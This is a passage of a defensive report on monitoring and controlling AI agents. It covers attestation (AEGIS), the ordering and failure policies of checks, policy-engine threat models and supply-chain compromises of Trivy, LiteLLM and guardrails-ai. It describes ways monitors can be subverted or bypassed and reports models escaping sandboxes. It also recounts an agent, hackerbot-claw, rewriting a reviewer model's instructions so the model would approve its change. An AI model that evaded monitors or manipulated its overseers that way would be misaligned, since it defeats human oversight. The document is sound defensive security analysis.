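The constraint manager signs each profile and ties it to the agent's job number so that nobody can substitute a looser one. While the job runs, the engine records six types of system call. Once a second, it signs a bundle of evidence and sends it to the verifier over a mutually authenticated connection. The verifier also sends random challenges to keep the engine from delaying its reports. The verifier then issues one of five verdicts, from compliant to critical, and records it in a tamper-evident log. Depending on the verdict, the enforcer can slow the job, cut off its access to shared storage, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

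"Attestation" here has yet another meaning: AEGIS attests to what an agent does.

The researchers tested four classes of attack. In two, the agent reads hostile instructions, either from shared research files or from temporary storage that several jobs on one machine use. In the third, a compromised tool returns the instructions in its output. In the fourth, one agent leaves sensitive data in a shared location and another sends it out. Each agent looks harmless on its own, so the verifier has to compare their actions.

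In a controlled test with one attack from each of four classes, AEGIS caught three without its signature layer, a list of known attack patterns that is off by default. It missed the compromised tool. With the signature layer on, it caught all four. A test this small is weak evidence of how often AEGIS would catch new attacks.

The 75% figure comes from a test that isolated each detection method. On a real machine, where the compromised tool also broke rules about sensitive files and outgoing data, AEGIS caught all four attacks in three trials each. But in the controlled test, a minimal policy that restricted only file paths caught none of the four, so the constraints have to cover more than file access.

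Three simpler defences (a network filter for sensitive data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox) each caught two of the controlled attacks. A tool that analysed each agent separately caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to predict the false-alarm rate on a busy cluster.

AEGIS is better at limiting an attack than at preventing one. In the real-machine tests, it took about half a second to detect each attack, and by then the agent had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes. That is very little research data, but it is enough for a password. Detection after half a second would also be too late to stop the billing company's agent from deploying bad code. A policy engine that holds the call until it decides whether to allow it is better for such actions.

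### If the verifier is not safe

AEGIS's design assumes that the kernel, the collector on each machine and the scheduler that runs the jobs are trustworthy. It also assumes that the attacker starts without administrator access and cannot get the verifier's signing keys. These assumptions are reasonable for testing whether AEGIS can recognise a hijacked agent, but they exclude attacks on AEGIS itself, so the 100% result is not evidence that it can withstand such attacks.

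A subverted collector could omit a file access from its evidence and sign the rest. The signature would be valid, and a random challenge would only prove that the false report was recent. A subverted verifier could do more harm, because it handles every agent on the cluster. It could report every agent as compliant, or cause the enforcer to suspend legitimate jobs. Somebody who controlled the scheduler could ignore an order to stop an agent.

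The assumptions are weakest for an agent that can break out of its environment. OpenAI's models did so in July, so an agent's initial permissions don't reliably limit what it can reach. Kernel monitoring is much harder for a subverted program to defeat than a check inside that program, but it doesn't protect against a subverted kernel.

A company can make the assumptions more plausible by running the verifier on separate machines and keeping its keys away from every account an agent can use. Remote attestation could help establish that each collector started with the right code. The company also has to protect the profiles. AEGIS can have a language model write a profile from a description of the task, and if the profile allows too much, the verifier will approve harmful behaviour even when it works as designed. Li, Niu and colleagues recommend human review of profiles where security matters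 most.

### The cost of separation

The farther a monitor is from the agent, the harder it is for the agent to tamper with, but the less of the agent's activity it may detect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a gateway cannot control an agent's reasoning, its reads from memory or its actions inside a sandbox. The billing company's gateway could receive a request to deploy with no sign that the idea came from a sentence hidden in a bug report.

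Some of the missing context concerns the order of events. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that its toolkit does not connect individually permitted actions that together do harm. Microsoft also says that some existing enforcement approaches do not model an agent's working loop, so they have no basis for deciding when to run a check or what information to collect.

The agent itself could send the missing context to the monitor, but Tran and colleagues warn that an attacker may manipulate what it sends. It is safer for the monitor to get the important facts elsewhere, such as the original task from the company's ticket system and the proposed change from its code repository. A small component inside the agent can still report other details, as long as its report can lead to a refusal or a closer look but never to an approval.

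A shared gateway gives the company one place to set rules and inspect traffic, but it is also a single point of failure. According to Istio's analysis of its waypoint proxies, a subverted waypoint can read, alter or drop the traffic of every service it handles. It cannot impersonate those services, because it has its own identity. But a compromised gateway that stores its users' passwords or provider keys would expose those as well. Attackers can also get in through a gateway's software supply chain, as happened with LiteLLM.

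Istio recommends separate gateways for sensitive services. The billing company could give production deployments their own gateway and let low-risk work share another. Each extra gateway needs its own credentials, rules and updates, so giving every agent its own gateway could leave the company with more than it can maintain.

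## The order of checks and what happens when one fails

A request can pass through several checks inside a single gateway, and each check receives only what the earlier ones pass on. Suppose the billing company's guardrail has two parts. A redactor replaces passwords in the agent's text with blanks, and a detector alerts the security team when the agent handles a production password. If the redactor runs first, the detector receives only blanks and never raises an alert. Testing each part separately would not reveal the fault, because both work as designed.

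The detector should therefore come first, then the redactor, then the log store, which would otherwise keep the passwords. Logging too early can also make the record inaccurate. If the agent asks to deploy the billing software in every region and a later component narrows the request to one, an entry written before the change records a deployment that never happened. The company can avoid this by logging both the agent's request, with secrets removed, and the call that the runtime executed. Comparing the two entries would show what the pipeline changed.

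### How Kubernetes orders its checks

Kubernetes has published rules for this problem in admission control, the stage where its API server checks a change to a cluster. The server can get help from other programs, called admission webhooks. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* distinguishes mutating webhooks, which can change a request, from validating webhooks, which can only accept or reject it.

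If the coding agent asks the cluster to run a new version of the billing software, the checks happen in this order:

1. The API server calls the mutating webhooks one after another. One might add a sidecar proxy, and another might set a rule for how every container gets its image.
2. If a webhook has changed the request, the API server reruns its own built-in mutating checks and may call some of the webhooks again.
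3. The API server checks that the resulting request is valid.
4. It calls the validating webhooks in parallel. A single rejection stops the request.
5. If none of them rejects it, the API server stores the result and the cluster acts on it.

The second step exists because no single order works in every case. If the webhook that sets the image rule runs before the one that adds the proxy, the rule is not applied to the proxy. By default, Kubernetes calls each webhook once per request, though a webhook's owner can opt in to repeat calls. If those repeat calls lead to further changes, Kubernetes does not guarantee another call.

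Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* adds that mutating webhooks have no stable order, so one may overwrite another's changes. They must also be safe to run twice. A webhook that adds a proxy without checking for an existing one could add a duplicate, making the whole request invalid.

Kubernetes guarantees that validating webhooks run after all changes to a request are complete, and its documentation recommends them for any check that must see the final request. The billing company can apply the same rule to tool calls. Its policy engine should check the exact call that the runtime will execute, after other components have finished redacting it or filling in defaults.

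A validating webhook's approval doesn't prove that a request was carried out, because another webhook may reject the request or the server may lose power before storing it. The API server's audit log can record each call to a mutating webhook, including its round, its position in the order and whether it changed the request. At a more detailed setting, the log also includes the change itself. Similar records from an AI gateway would let an investigator determine which component altered a tool call.

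Putting checks in the right order does not help if a request never matches a check's rules. In an example from Kubernetes, a webhook checks deployments only when they use an old version of the API. Kubernetes 1.16 removed that version, and the webhook does not check deployments that use the newer one. An AI gateway could have the same gap if a model provider introduced a new type of request and the guardrail's rules covered only the old type. The company should test which requests its checks cover after every upgrade.

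### When a check does not answer

A check in the right place can still fail to reply. A system that fails open then lets the request through, while one that fails closed blocks it. By default, the Kubernetes API server rejects a request if a webhook doesn't reply within ten seconds. Operators can set this limit anywhere from 1 to 30 seconds and can configure the server to fail open instead.

A short calculation shows how much this choice matters. Suppose each request needs five checks, each check is available 99.9% of the time, and their outages are independent. The share of time when all five are available is

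0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995, or 99.5%.

At least one check is therefore down about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year. If the company's agents make 10 million requests, spread evenly over the year, about 50,000 of them arrive during an outage. A pipeline that fails closed blocks all 50,000, including the harmless ones. If it fails open, it lets them through without at least one check, and about 100 of them go through without two or more.

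Outages are rarely independent, because monitors often share a server, a network or an identity service. If a single shared fault caused all the downtime, only about 10,000 requests would arrive during an outage, but each would miss all five checks. A calculation that assumes independent outages can therefore overstate how many requests lose a check and understate how much protection each affected request loses.

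It also assumes that outages are unrelated to the requests. Someone who can overload a monitor can choose when it goes down, and an agent could benefit from an outage that nobody planned. If the policy engine refuses a call and then goes down, a runtime that fails open will allow the same call when the agent tries again. The runtime can prevent this by remembering refusals for the rest of the task.

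Failing closed is the better choice when an action is hard to reverse. The billing company can wait an hour for a deployment, but it may not be able to undo a bad one before customers receive wrong invoices. Failing closed also removes the incentive to disable a monitor to get past it. But the agent may try to work around the restriction, as models did in several of Anthropic's October cases, so failing closed is effective only if the company has also blocked the other ways to take the action.

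The argument for failing open is that failing closed interrupts work. If the check were unavailable for 0.5% of requests, scattered at random, a repair that needed 50 calls would have about a 22% chance of being interrupted at least once. Outages usually come in blocks, so fewer repairs would be interrupted, but each might stall for much longer. Failing closed can even block the repair that would end the outage. Frequent interruptions also create pressure to remove the check altogether, which would be worse than skipping it for 0.5% of requests.

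Operators can relieve some of that pressure by finding out why requests fail. Kubernetes counts requests that a webhook rejected separately from those that the API server rejected because the webhook did not respond properly. Without separate counts, developers might blame an overly strict policy for failures caused by an unreliable webhook.

*Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends letting mutating webhooks fail open and then having a validating check examine the final request. The billing company could let its redactor fail open if a separate check then blocked any text that still contained a password. Text without passwords would still get through while the redactor was down. The redactor and the check must be separate programs, or a single outage would disable both.

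Running several copies of a monitor reduces outages under either policy. If their failures were independent, three copies that each worked 99.9% of the time would all be down at once only a billionth of the time. But they usually run the same code with the same settings, so a bad update can stop all three.

Another option is to remove the network call. Kubernetes recommends writing simple rules in a small language that the API server evaluates itself, so the check doesn't depend on a webhook server that could go down. The billing company's runtime could check tool calls against a list of permitted tools in the same way, but a learned classifier would probably still need a separate service.

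### Thirteen threats to a policy engine

Neither failure policy applies if the pipeline has no record that a check should run, or if the check runs but has nothing to enforce. The *Kyverno End User Threat Model and Hardening Guide* (April 2026) describes both problems in Kyverno, an open-source policy engine that works as a Kubernetes admission controller. The guide is by ControlPlane, a security consultancy, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and Kyverno.

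The guide covers Kyverno 1.17.1 in two example systems: a single cluster, and a central hub that distributes policies to several clusters. ControlPlane considered five kinds of adversary, from cluster administrators to outside vandals with common tools, and rated the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. It left out malicious maintainers of Kyverno and highly capable attackers such as states. The exercise identifies what could go wrong but not how often it does, because it was not a penetration test.

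ControlPlane found 13 threats and rated six of them high and seven medium. The table sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Threats | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Requests skip Kyverno when it is down or slow (high). A rule depends on an outside service, which may fail or receive sensitive data (medium). | Fail closed in production, run three copies and alert on outages. Keep such services inside the cluster and limit which addresses Kyverno can contact. |
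| Exceptions and gaps | No rule blocks unsigned software images (high). Exceptions are too broad (high). Rules record violations without blocking them (medium). Kyverno's own namespace is exempt (medium). | Require signatures from every image source. Review exceptions and give them an expiry date. Set production rules to block. Protect the exempt namespace with Kubernetes' own checks. |
| Policy distribution | Clusters accept unsigned policies (high). An intruder takes over the hub (high). Lax test policies reach production (medium). One account can change both software images and policies (medium). | Sign policies and verify them before use. Give the hub the strictest access controls. Review policies before they reach production. Use separate accounts. |
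| Authority to edit | Too many accounts can change policies or webhook settings (high). Any program can contact Kyverno over the network (medium). Too many accounts can change its namespace (medium). | Let only the platform team make changes, and alert on every change. Admit network traffic only from the API server and approved monitoring systems. |

ControlPlane concluded that the biggest risks often come from misconfiguration, not from flaws in Kyverno's code. One example is rules that only record violations. Kyverno uses this mode by default, and so do most of its sample policies, so that new users don't disrupt their clusters. A company can therefore install dozens of policies and receive regular reports without blocking anything. You couldn't see this in availability figures, because Kyverno is running normally.

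Exceptions can also make the reports misleading. When an exception covers a program, Kyverno records the rule as skipped rather than violated. A new exception can therefore remove an old violation from the reports at the next scan, although nobody has fixed the program. A 2024 vulnerability let a user with permission to create exceptions in one namespace bypass policies in others. Kyverno leaves exceptions off by default, and the guide recommends accepting them from only one tightly controlled namespace.

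If one account can write to the storage for both software and policies, an intruder can replace a program and remove the rule that would have blocked it. Signed policies limit the damage, but the signing system then needs protection. Keeping the signing key in a hardware module prevents its theft, but an intruder who controls the signing system can still use the module to sign a false policy.

Kyverno exempts its own namespace so that it can restart after an outage. Without the exemption, if Kyverno went down while failing closed, the API server would reject new copies of it because no running copy could approve them. *Admission Webhook Good Practices* warns about a similar loop between two webhooks that check each other's programs. If both go down, neither can restart. The billing company would have this problem if its guardrail and policy engine each had to approve every restart of the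 other. It needs a recovery path outside the loop that only a few people, and no agents, can use.

### A second threat model

The Kubernetes security group had earlier written its own threat model for admission controllers. Its 2022 summary, *Securing Admission Controllers*, is much shorter but, like ControlPlane, recommends that operators restrict who can edit the controls, review their settings regularly and limit the controller's access to outside networks.

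ControlPlane recommends that every production webhook fail closed. The Kubernetes group calls this a trade-off that depends on the cluster, and suggests that critical checks fail closed and less critical ones fail open. The Kubernetes group's approach suits AI agents better because their monitors examine many small steps with very different consequences. Blocking a deployment for ten minutes is a reasonable precaution, but the same delay for every file an agent reads would stop most of its work for little benefit.

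The Kubernetes group also recommends a separate webhook service for each cluster, so that an attack on one affects fewer systems. ControlPlane's hub design runs a separate copy of Kyverno in each cluster but still distributes policies from one place. Separate monitors can therefore still fail together if they all accept rules from the same source.

### Protecting the list of checks

Kubernetes does not send changes in webhook settings to the webhooks themselves, because a faulty webhook could otherwise block its own repair. An account with enough permissions can therefore delete a webhook's entry without any webhook being able to block the deletion. The API server then stops calling the deleted webhook, so its rule for handling failed calls never applies.

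ControlPlane suggests protecting these settings with Kubernetes' built-in admission policies, which do not depend on Kyverno. However, Kubernetes (2026) explained in May that ordinary built-in policies do not apply to admission settings either. They can protect Kyverno's own policies, but not the entry that makes the API server call Kyverno, so restricting who can edit that entry is essential.

Kubernetes 1.36 added an experimental alternative in which an operator can store admission policies as files on the API server's disk, and the server loads them before it accepts any requests. Nobody can delete these policies through the API, and they can block changes to the other admission settings. They also apply from startup, whereas a new or restored cluster may otherwise accept requests before its policies exist. If a policy blocks something by mistake, an administrator can correct the file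 directly.

If one of these files is invalid at startup, the API server does not start. If somebody introduces an error later, the server keeps using the last valid version and logs the problem. This avoids both a sudden outage and a period without rules, but the old rules may lack an urgent new restriction, so somebody has to notice the log message.

The billing company's gateway could treat its signed list of monitors the same way. It would refuse to start without a valid list. If an update failed verification, it would keep the current list and send an alert.

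Moving policies to disk transfers the power to change them to whoever can edit those files. Each API server also reads its own copy, so two servers can end up with different rules. Kubernetes publishes a digest of each server's configuration, which lets operators detect the difference.

### What happens when an agent's supervisor stops

An AI agent can keep working between requests, which raises a problem that admission control does not. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, is an example. It is part of the Open Agent Safety Platform, which NVIDIA (2026) introduced in September.

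In NVIDIA's description, each sandbox limits which files and networks the agent and any programs it starts can use. All network traffic must pass through a supervisor outside the agent's workload. The supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. It also keeps the real credentials for outside services and inserts them into a request only after the access checks pass.

The supervisor therefore changes a request after approving it, which seems to break the rule that the final check should come last. This is reasonable if the supervisor adds only the credential, because adding it after approval keeps it away from the agent.

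If the supervisor stopped, the agent would presumably lose its network connection and access to those credentials, so its requests to outside services would fail closed. But it might still be able to edit files and run programs inside the sandbox. NVIDIA's overview does not specify whether the agent would continue, pause or shut down.

At the billing company, an agent that kept working while the supervisor was unavailable could spend an hour preparing a large code change and submit it when the supervisor returned. The supervisor would then check the change without having observed any network requests the agent had tried to make during that hour. Pausing the agent would prevent this and preserve its progress, but a brief fault in a shared component could halt many agents at once.

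OpenShell also has a central gateway that manages policies for many sandboxes. NVIDIA's overview does not specify whether a supervisor keeps enforcing its current policy if it loses contact with this gateway. Keeping the last valid policy, as Kubernetes does with its files, would be a sensible default. Before relying on such a product, a company can settle both points by stopping each component in a test environment while an agent is working.

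The platform has two features that address other failures in this section. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, it can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its sandbox. This could still work if the agent had taken over the machine where its supervisor runs. OpenShell also includes a tool that uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within limits the operator has set. If they don't, the tool can identify an action that would exceed those limits. This could help reviewers find an overly broad exception before it takes effect, but the check covers only the permissions the tool models.

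### Choosing a policy for each monitor

The billing company does not need one failure policy for its whole pipeline. A reasonable arrangement would be:

| Part that does not answer | What the pipeline does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Blocks all requests to the model provider | Any other route would bypass the guardrail |
| Guardrail | Holds text that is about to leave the company | Nobody can recall a password after it has left |
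| Policy engine | Blocks deployments and other actions that are hard to reverse, but allows a short list of low-risk calls, such as reading the billing code | The agent can continue some of its work safely |
| Log store | Keeps records in a queue on the gateway, and stops the agent if the queue fills | A late record is still useful, but a missing one is not |
| Human reviewer | Treats the request as refused after a fixed time | Silence is not approval |

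The company should write the list of low-risk calls in advance and keep it where the agent cannot change it.

Human review also takes longer than most automated systems allow. Kubernetes waits at most 30 seconds for a webhook to respond, which is normally too short for a person to read a code change and reply. The reviewer should approve the exact change beforehand, and the automated check can look for that approval when the agent asks to deploy.

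If a monitor only reads records afterwards, as OpenAI's did, an outage delays its alerts but doesn't let through any action it would have blocked. The company can accept this delay for routine work if the records survive and the monitor later processes all of them.

Finally, somebody must be able to bypass a strict policy when it blocks an urgent repair. *Dynamic Admission Control* gives an example where people with a special permission can bypass one particular check in an emergency. The billing company could do the same for its policy engine, as long as no agent can use the permission. Each use should alert a second person, who can confirm afterwards that the check is active again.

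## Attacks on the software that monitors are built from

Even if the billing company names its monitors correctly, places them well and chooses sensible failure policies, it may install a monitor whose code somebody has already corrupted. Few companies write all their own monitoring software. A guardrail or gateway usually includes many open-source packages, and the company's build system may download new versions of them automatically. An attacker who corrupts one of those packages can subvert the monitor without breaking into the company's network.

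Monitoring software is an attractive target because many companies install the same few products and give them valuable access. A security scanner often runs inside the system that builds and publishes a company's software, and can read that system's passwords and keys. An AI gateway may hold the keys to every model provider the company uses. In 2020, attackers exploited a similar position by hiding a back door in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds network-monitoring product used by US government agencies and large companies.

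### The takeover of Trivy's repository

Trivy is an open-source tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua Security maintains it, and thousands of organisations run it in their build pipelines, the automated steps that test, package and publish code. The makers of at least one AI gateway used Trivy to check their own software, although it doesn't inspect AI agents.

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began searching public projects for badly configured build pipelines. It described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. That description may be exaggerated. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, counted at least seven targets, including projects belonging to Microsoft and Datadog.

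Estimates of its success also differ. Cohen lists three projects where the attacker's code ran, InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* gives five, and Sharma gives both "at least 4" and "at least 6". Successes are hard to count partly because some of the evidence is indirect, such as a build step that took minutes instead of milliseconds.

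Several targets had pipelines that ran outsiders' proposed code with the project's own permissions. On March 1, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warned about the campaign in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026). It gave projects familiar advice: keep untrusted code out of privileged pipelines, give each pipeline as few permissions as possible, and require a maintainer's approval before running an outsider's contribution. According to BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026), a scanning tool had identified the weakness in Trivy's pipeline months earlier, but nobody had fixed it.

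Trivy suffered the worst damage. On February 28, the attacker used a stolen access token to make the project's repository private and put an empty one in its place. The attacker also deleted releases 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 and published a suspicious file as part of Trivy's extension for a popular code editor. Aqua Security removed the file, restored the repository and republished the latest version. The company believed people who had installed Trivy through container images or package managers were unaffected.

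It is not certain who first stole the token. Sharma attributes the takeover to hackerbot-claw. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) refers only to "attackers", and BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* links the February attack to its report on MegaGame10418, a different name.

### Trivy's second compromise

Trivy's maintainers disclosed the attack on March 1 and began replacing the project's credentials. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), they did not cancel all the old credentials at once, and the replacement took a few days. GitHub says the attacker may therefore have used a token that still worked to copy the new secrets as the maintainers created them. Aqua Security says more definitely that the attacker kept access through credentials that were still valid.

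On March 19, the attacker used that access to publish malicious code through Trivy's normal channels. GitHub's advisory gives these exposure times:

| Component | Malicious versions | Available for |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy itself | 0.69.4 | About 3 hours on March 19 |
| trivy-action, which runs Trivy in a build pipeline | 76 of its 77 version tags | About 12 hours from March 19 |
| setup-trivy, which installs Trivy in a build pipeline | All 7 version tags | About 4 hours on March 19 |
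| Trivy images on Docker Hub, a public image store | 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | About 10 hours from March 22 |

A version tag is a label, such as 0.34.0, that points to one state of a project's code. Whoever controls the project can usually move the tag to a different state. The attacker pointed old tags at new, malicious code, so companies that had chosen an old version and never changed their settings still received it.

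The malicious trivy-action collected cloud keys, access tokens, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, then ran the genuine scan. Aqua Security notes that users saw the output they expected, so a company that checked only whether its scanner had run and produced a report would have found nothing wrong.

The March 22 images appeared while Aqua Security was bringing in an outside response team, confirming that the attacker had regained access. Aqua Security found no sign that its commercial products were affected. It builds them on separate systems and adds new open-source code only after a delay and a security review.

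The best-documented victim is the European Commission. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attacker got in through Trivy. The Commission had received a malicious version through its ordinary software updates. On March 19, the attacker obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts five days later, and by then the attacker could copy data belonging to as many as 71 clients of the Commission's web-hosting service. The stolen data came to about 91.7 gigabytes compressed and included names, email addresses and some email content. An extortion group published it on March 28. CERT-EU found no sign that the attacker had altered any websites.

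In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk apologised on behalf of the project for failing to protect its supply chain adequately. The maintainers replaced every credential, tightened the release process and added protection against changes to published releases.

The billing company could make the same mistake if someone stole its gateway's credentials. It should cancel all the old credentials before creating new ones, or at least create the new ones somewhere the old ones don't give access to. Cancelling the old credentials may stop the gateway for a while, and finding them all will take longer if the company has never listed them. SPIRE's one-hour certificates help because they expire even if somebody forgets to cancel them.

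### The LiteLLM gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway that can send requests to many model providers. Trend Micro notes that other programs, from basic scripts to advanced coding agents, install it as a dependency. A company can therefore have LiteLLM on its machines without having chosen to install it.

On March 24, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attacker bypassed the project's release process and uploaded them directly. The malicious versions searched the machines they were installed on for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to an address that did not belong to LiteLLM.

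The LiteLLM team believes the attack began with Trivy, which it used to scan its code for vulnerabilities. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the malicious releases, without qualification, to a token exposed through Trivy. If this is right, a compromised security scanner let the attacker compromise an AI gateway five days later.

The two accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI says two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and publishes a breakdown of 79 minutes until the first report and another 72 until quarantine (the missing minute is presumably due to rounding). LiteLLM tells users to check any installation made up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the time it gives for the first upload.

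PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, nearly three times the figure of over 40,000 in InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). PyPI also used the count to estimate how many users automatically accept the newest version. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so over 152 minutes one would expect

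1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000 installations.

The malicious downloads were about 46% of that, within PyPI's published range of 40% to 50%. The calculation assumes that March 24 was an ordinary day. It also counts downloads rather than victims, and one company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times.

The attack might have lasted longer without a bug in the malware. According to Trend Micro, the bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, which is how people noticed it.

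Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions. LiteLLM paused new releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. It built its next version, 1.83.0, on a rebuilt pipeline that runs different stages in separate environments, and it now signs its container images.

Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, was the first victim to come forward. The company describes itself as one of thousands affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The extortion group Lapsus$ released data that it said came from Mercor, but SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* says it is unclear how the group got the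 data.

In August, eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reported much larger figures from the security company CloudSEK, which estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines. Corgea (2026) warns that such figures do not show that LiteLLM alone was responsible, and cites a count of 2,186 organisations for the whole campaign from March 19 to 24. The pipeline estimate deserves particular caution because it almost equals the 433,909 files that another company, Hudson Rock, found in an archive of stolen data, and only 118,829 of those files were records from build machines.

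### A guardrail library

guardrails-ai is an open-source Python library for checking what goes into and comes out of a language model. Of the packages in this sequence, it is the closest to the billing company's guardrail. On May 11, at about 6 p.m. Pacific time, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, on PyPI. Security researchers identified it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project, according to GitHub's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026).

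The maintainers found no evidence that the attacker had taken user data through their own systems. That is only mildly reassuring, because malware on a customer's machine would normally send stolen data straight to the attacker. The maintainers told anyone who had installed the version to treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace every credential on it. Two days later, they also cancelled all keys to two of their online services. At first, users could only go back to version 0.10.0, but Debian's *CVE-2026-45758* also lists 0.10.2 as safe.

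OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026) records that Google's open-source security team linked the release to a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud and to a criminal group, TeamPCP. The worm stole credentials and used them to infect every other package they gave access to. The Trivy malware also contained TeamPCP's name. Aqua Security considers the attribution plausible but notes that somebody could have planted the name to mislead investigators.

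A separate flaw in guardrails-ai could have been more dangerous for oversight. Users can download individual checks, called validators, from an online hub. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* lists a vulnerability in versions up to 0.6.7 that let a malicious validator package run its own code during installation. Users therefore had to trust the hub as well as PyPI.

### Stolen credentials and false verdicts

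Reports on the Trivy, LiteLLM and guardrails-ai attacks all describe the theft of credentials. So does Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised*, which covers two malicious releases of a Microsoft library for building AI agents. The attackers could sell the credentials, exploit them, or use them to publish more malware. PyPI describes a cycle in which credentials stolen from one developer's machine let the attacker corrupt the next project.

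None of these accounts describes an attacker making a scanner, gateway or guardrail approve something it would otherwise have refused. The LiteLLM malware ran inside the gateway's server program, so the attackers may well have had the access to force such an approval. They apparently had no reason to, since a stolen cloud key is worth money to almost anyone, while a false approval is useful only to someone who wants a particular company's agent to do a particular thing.

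False approvals could also be harder to notice than data theft. Stolen data has to leave the machine, and one of the Commission's first alerts was for unusual network traffic. A guardrail that wrongly approved one request in a thousand would not cause unusual traffic. The absence of false approvals of this kind from these accounts is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried to cause them.

hackerbot-claw came close to trying it. One of its targets, a project called ambient-code/platform, used Claude to review proposed changes. The reviewing model took some of its instructions from a file in the project, and the pipeline loaded the version of that file in the proposed change. The bot submitted a change that rewrote the instructions, directing the model to edit the project and post a comment approving the change. A self-described AI agent was thus trying to rewrite its monitor's instructions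 so that the monitor would approve its work.

The attempt failed. According to Sharma, the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the manipulation, refused to follow the instructions and warned the maintainers not to accept the change. The bot tried again with subtler wording and got the same result. Sharma also credits the pipeline's limits on the model's tools, which let it read and comment but not edit files. Those limits would have blocked the edit, but only the model's judgement prevented the false approval, because its job as reviewer was to post comments.

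The company would do better to load the reviewer's instructions from the version of the project that the maintainers have already approved. It could also require a person to approve any change to those instructions. Both measures follow from the rule that no agent should have authority over its own monitor, and neither depends on the model recognising an attack.

Wes (2026) argues in *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer* that attackers now combine malicious packages with attempts to influence the review. The claim comes from a security vendor's blog, and the ambient-code case is a single failed attempt, so it is too early to call this a trend. But as more projects let models review their code, attackers will have more reason to try.

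### What build provenance proves

After these incidents, many projects adopted or recommended stronger ways to prove where a package came from. The main standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), defines build levels with increasingly strict requirements for build provenance, the signed record of a package's origin.

| Build level | Main requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
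| 1 | The package has provenance | Users can see how the package was supposedly built, but someone could forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the provenance | An outsider cannot forge a record that names a project the outsider does not control |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys out of their reach | One build cannot contaminate another or sign in its name |

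Level 2 works well against impostors. If somebody uploads a fake guardrail package under a confusingly similar name, its provenance cannot accurately show the real project's repository as its source, so a company that requires that repository would reject the package.

The attack on TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries, showed a limit of Level 2. On May 11, the same day as the guardrails-ai attack, an attacker published 84 malicious versions across 42 TanStack packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript. All 84 versions carried valid provenance that named the correct repository and build process. The worm went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the AI company Mistral.

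The provenance was also accurate, because TanStack's real release pipeline had run. But an outsider's code had contaminated files that the pipeline reused from earlier work, and the hostile code then used the pipeline's identity to sign and publish the packages. The signature check passed because the attacker used the genuine signing process.

The SLSA project puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, because the build service did not isolate builds from each other or keep the signing identity away from code running in the build. Level 3, SLSA's strictest build level, requires both. Several reports described these packages as having valid Level 3 provenance, which would suggest that the strictest level had failed. The project disputes this and concludes that a service meeting Level 3 would have blocked the route this attacker took.

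SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its argument is convincing because the attack broke rules that Level 3 states explicitly. The level describes the build service, and a valid signature doesn't show which level the service reached. So a vendor that advertises "Level 3" should be able to name the service that built its guardrail and explain how that service isolates builds.

Level 3 would not have fixed the original mistake of running an outsider's code with the project's permissions. An attacker could still use that mistake to steal other credentials. A project at Level 3 also still has to trust somebody. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by using a shared build process instead of writing its own, so whoever controls the shared process becomes a root of trust.

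The TanStack attack also shows a limit of the advice PyPI gave after the LiteLLM attack. PyPI recommended Trusted Publishers, in which a build service gets a short-lived token for each release, so the project has no permanent token for an attacker to steal. LiteLLM has since adopted this. It is an improvement, but the TanStack attacker took a short-lived token during a build and used it immediately.

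### What policy adds

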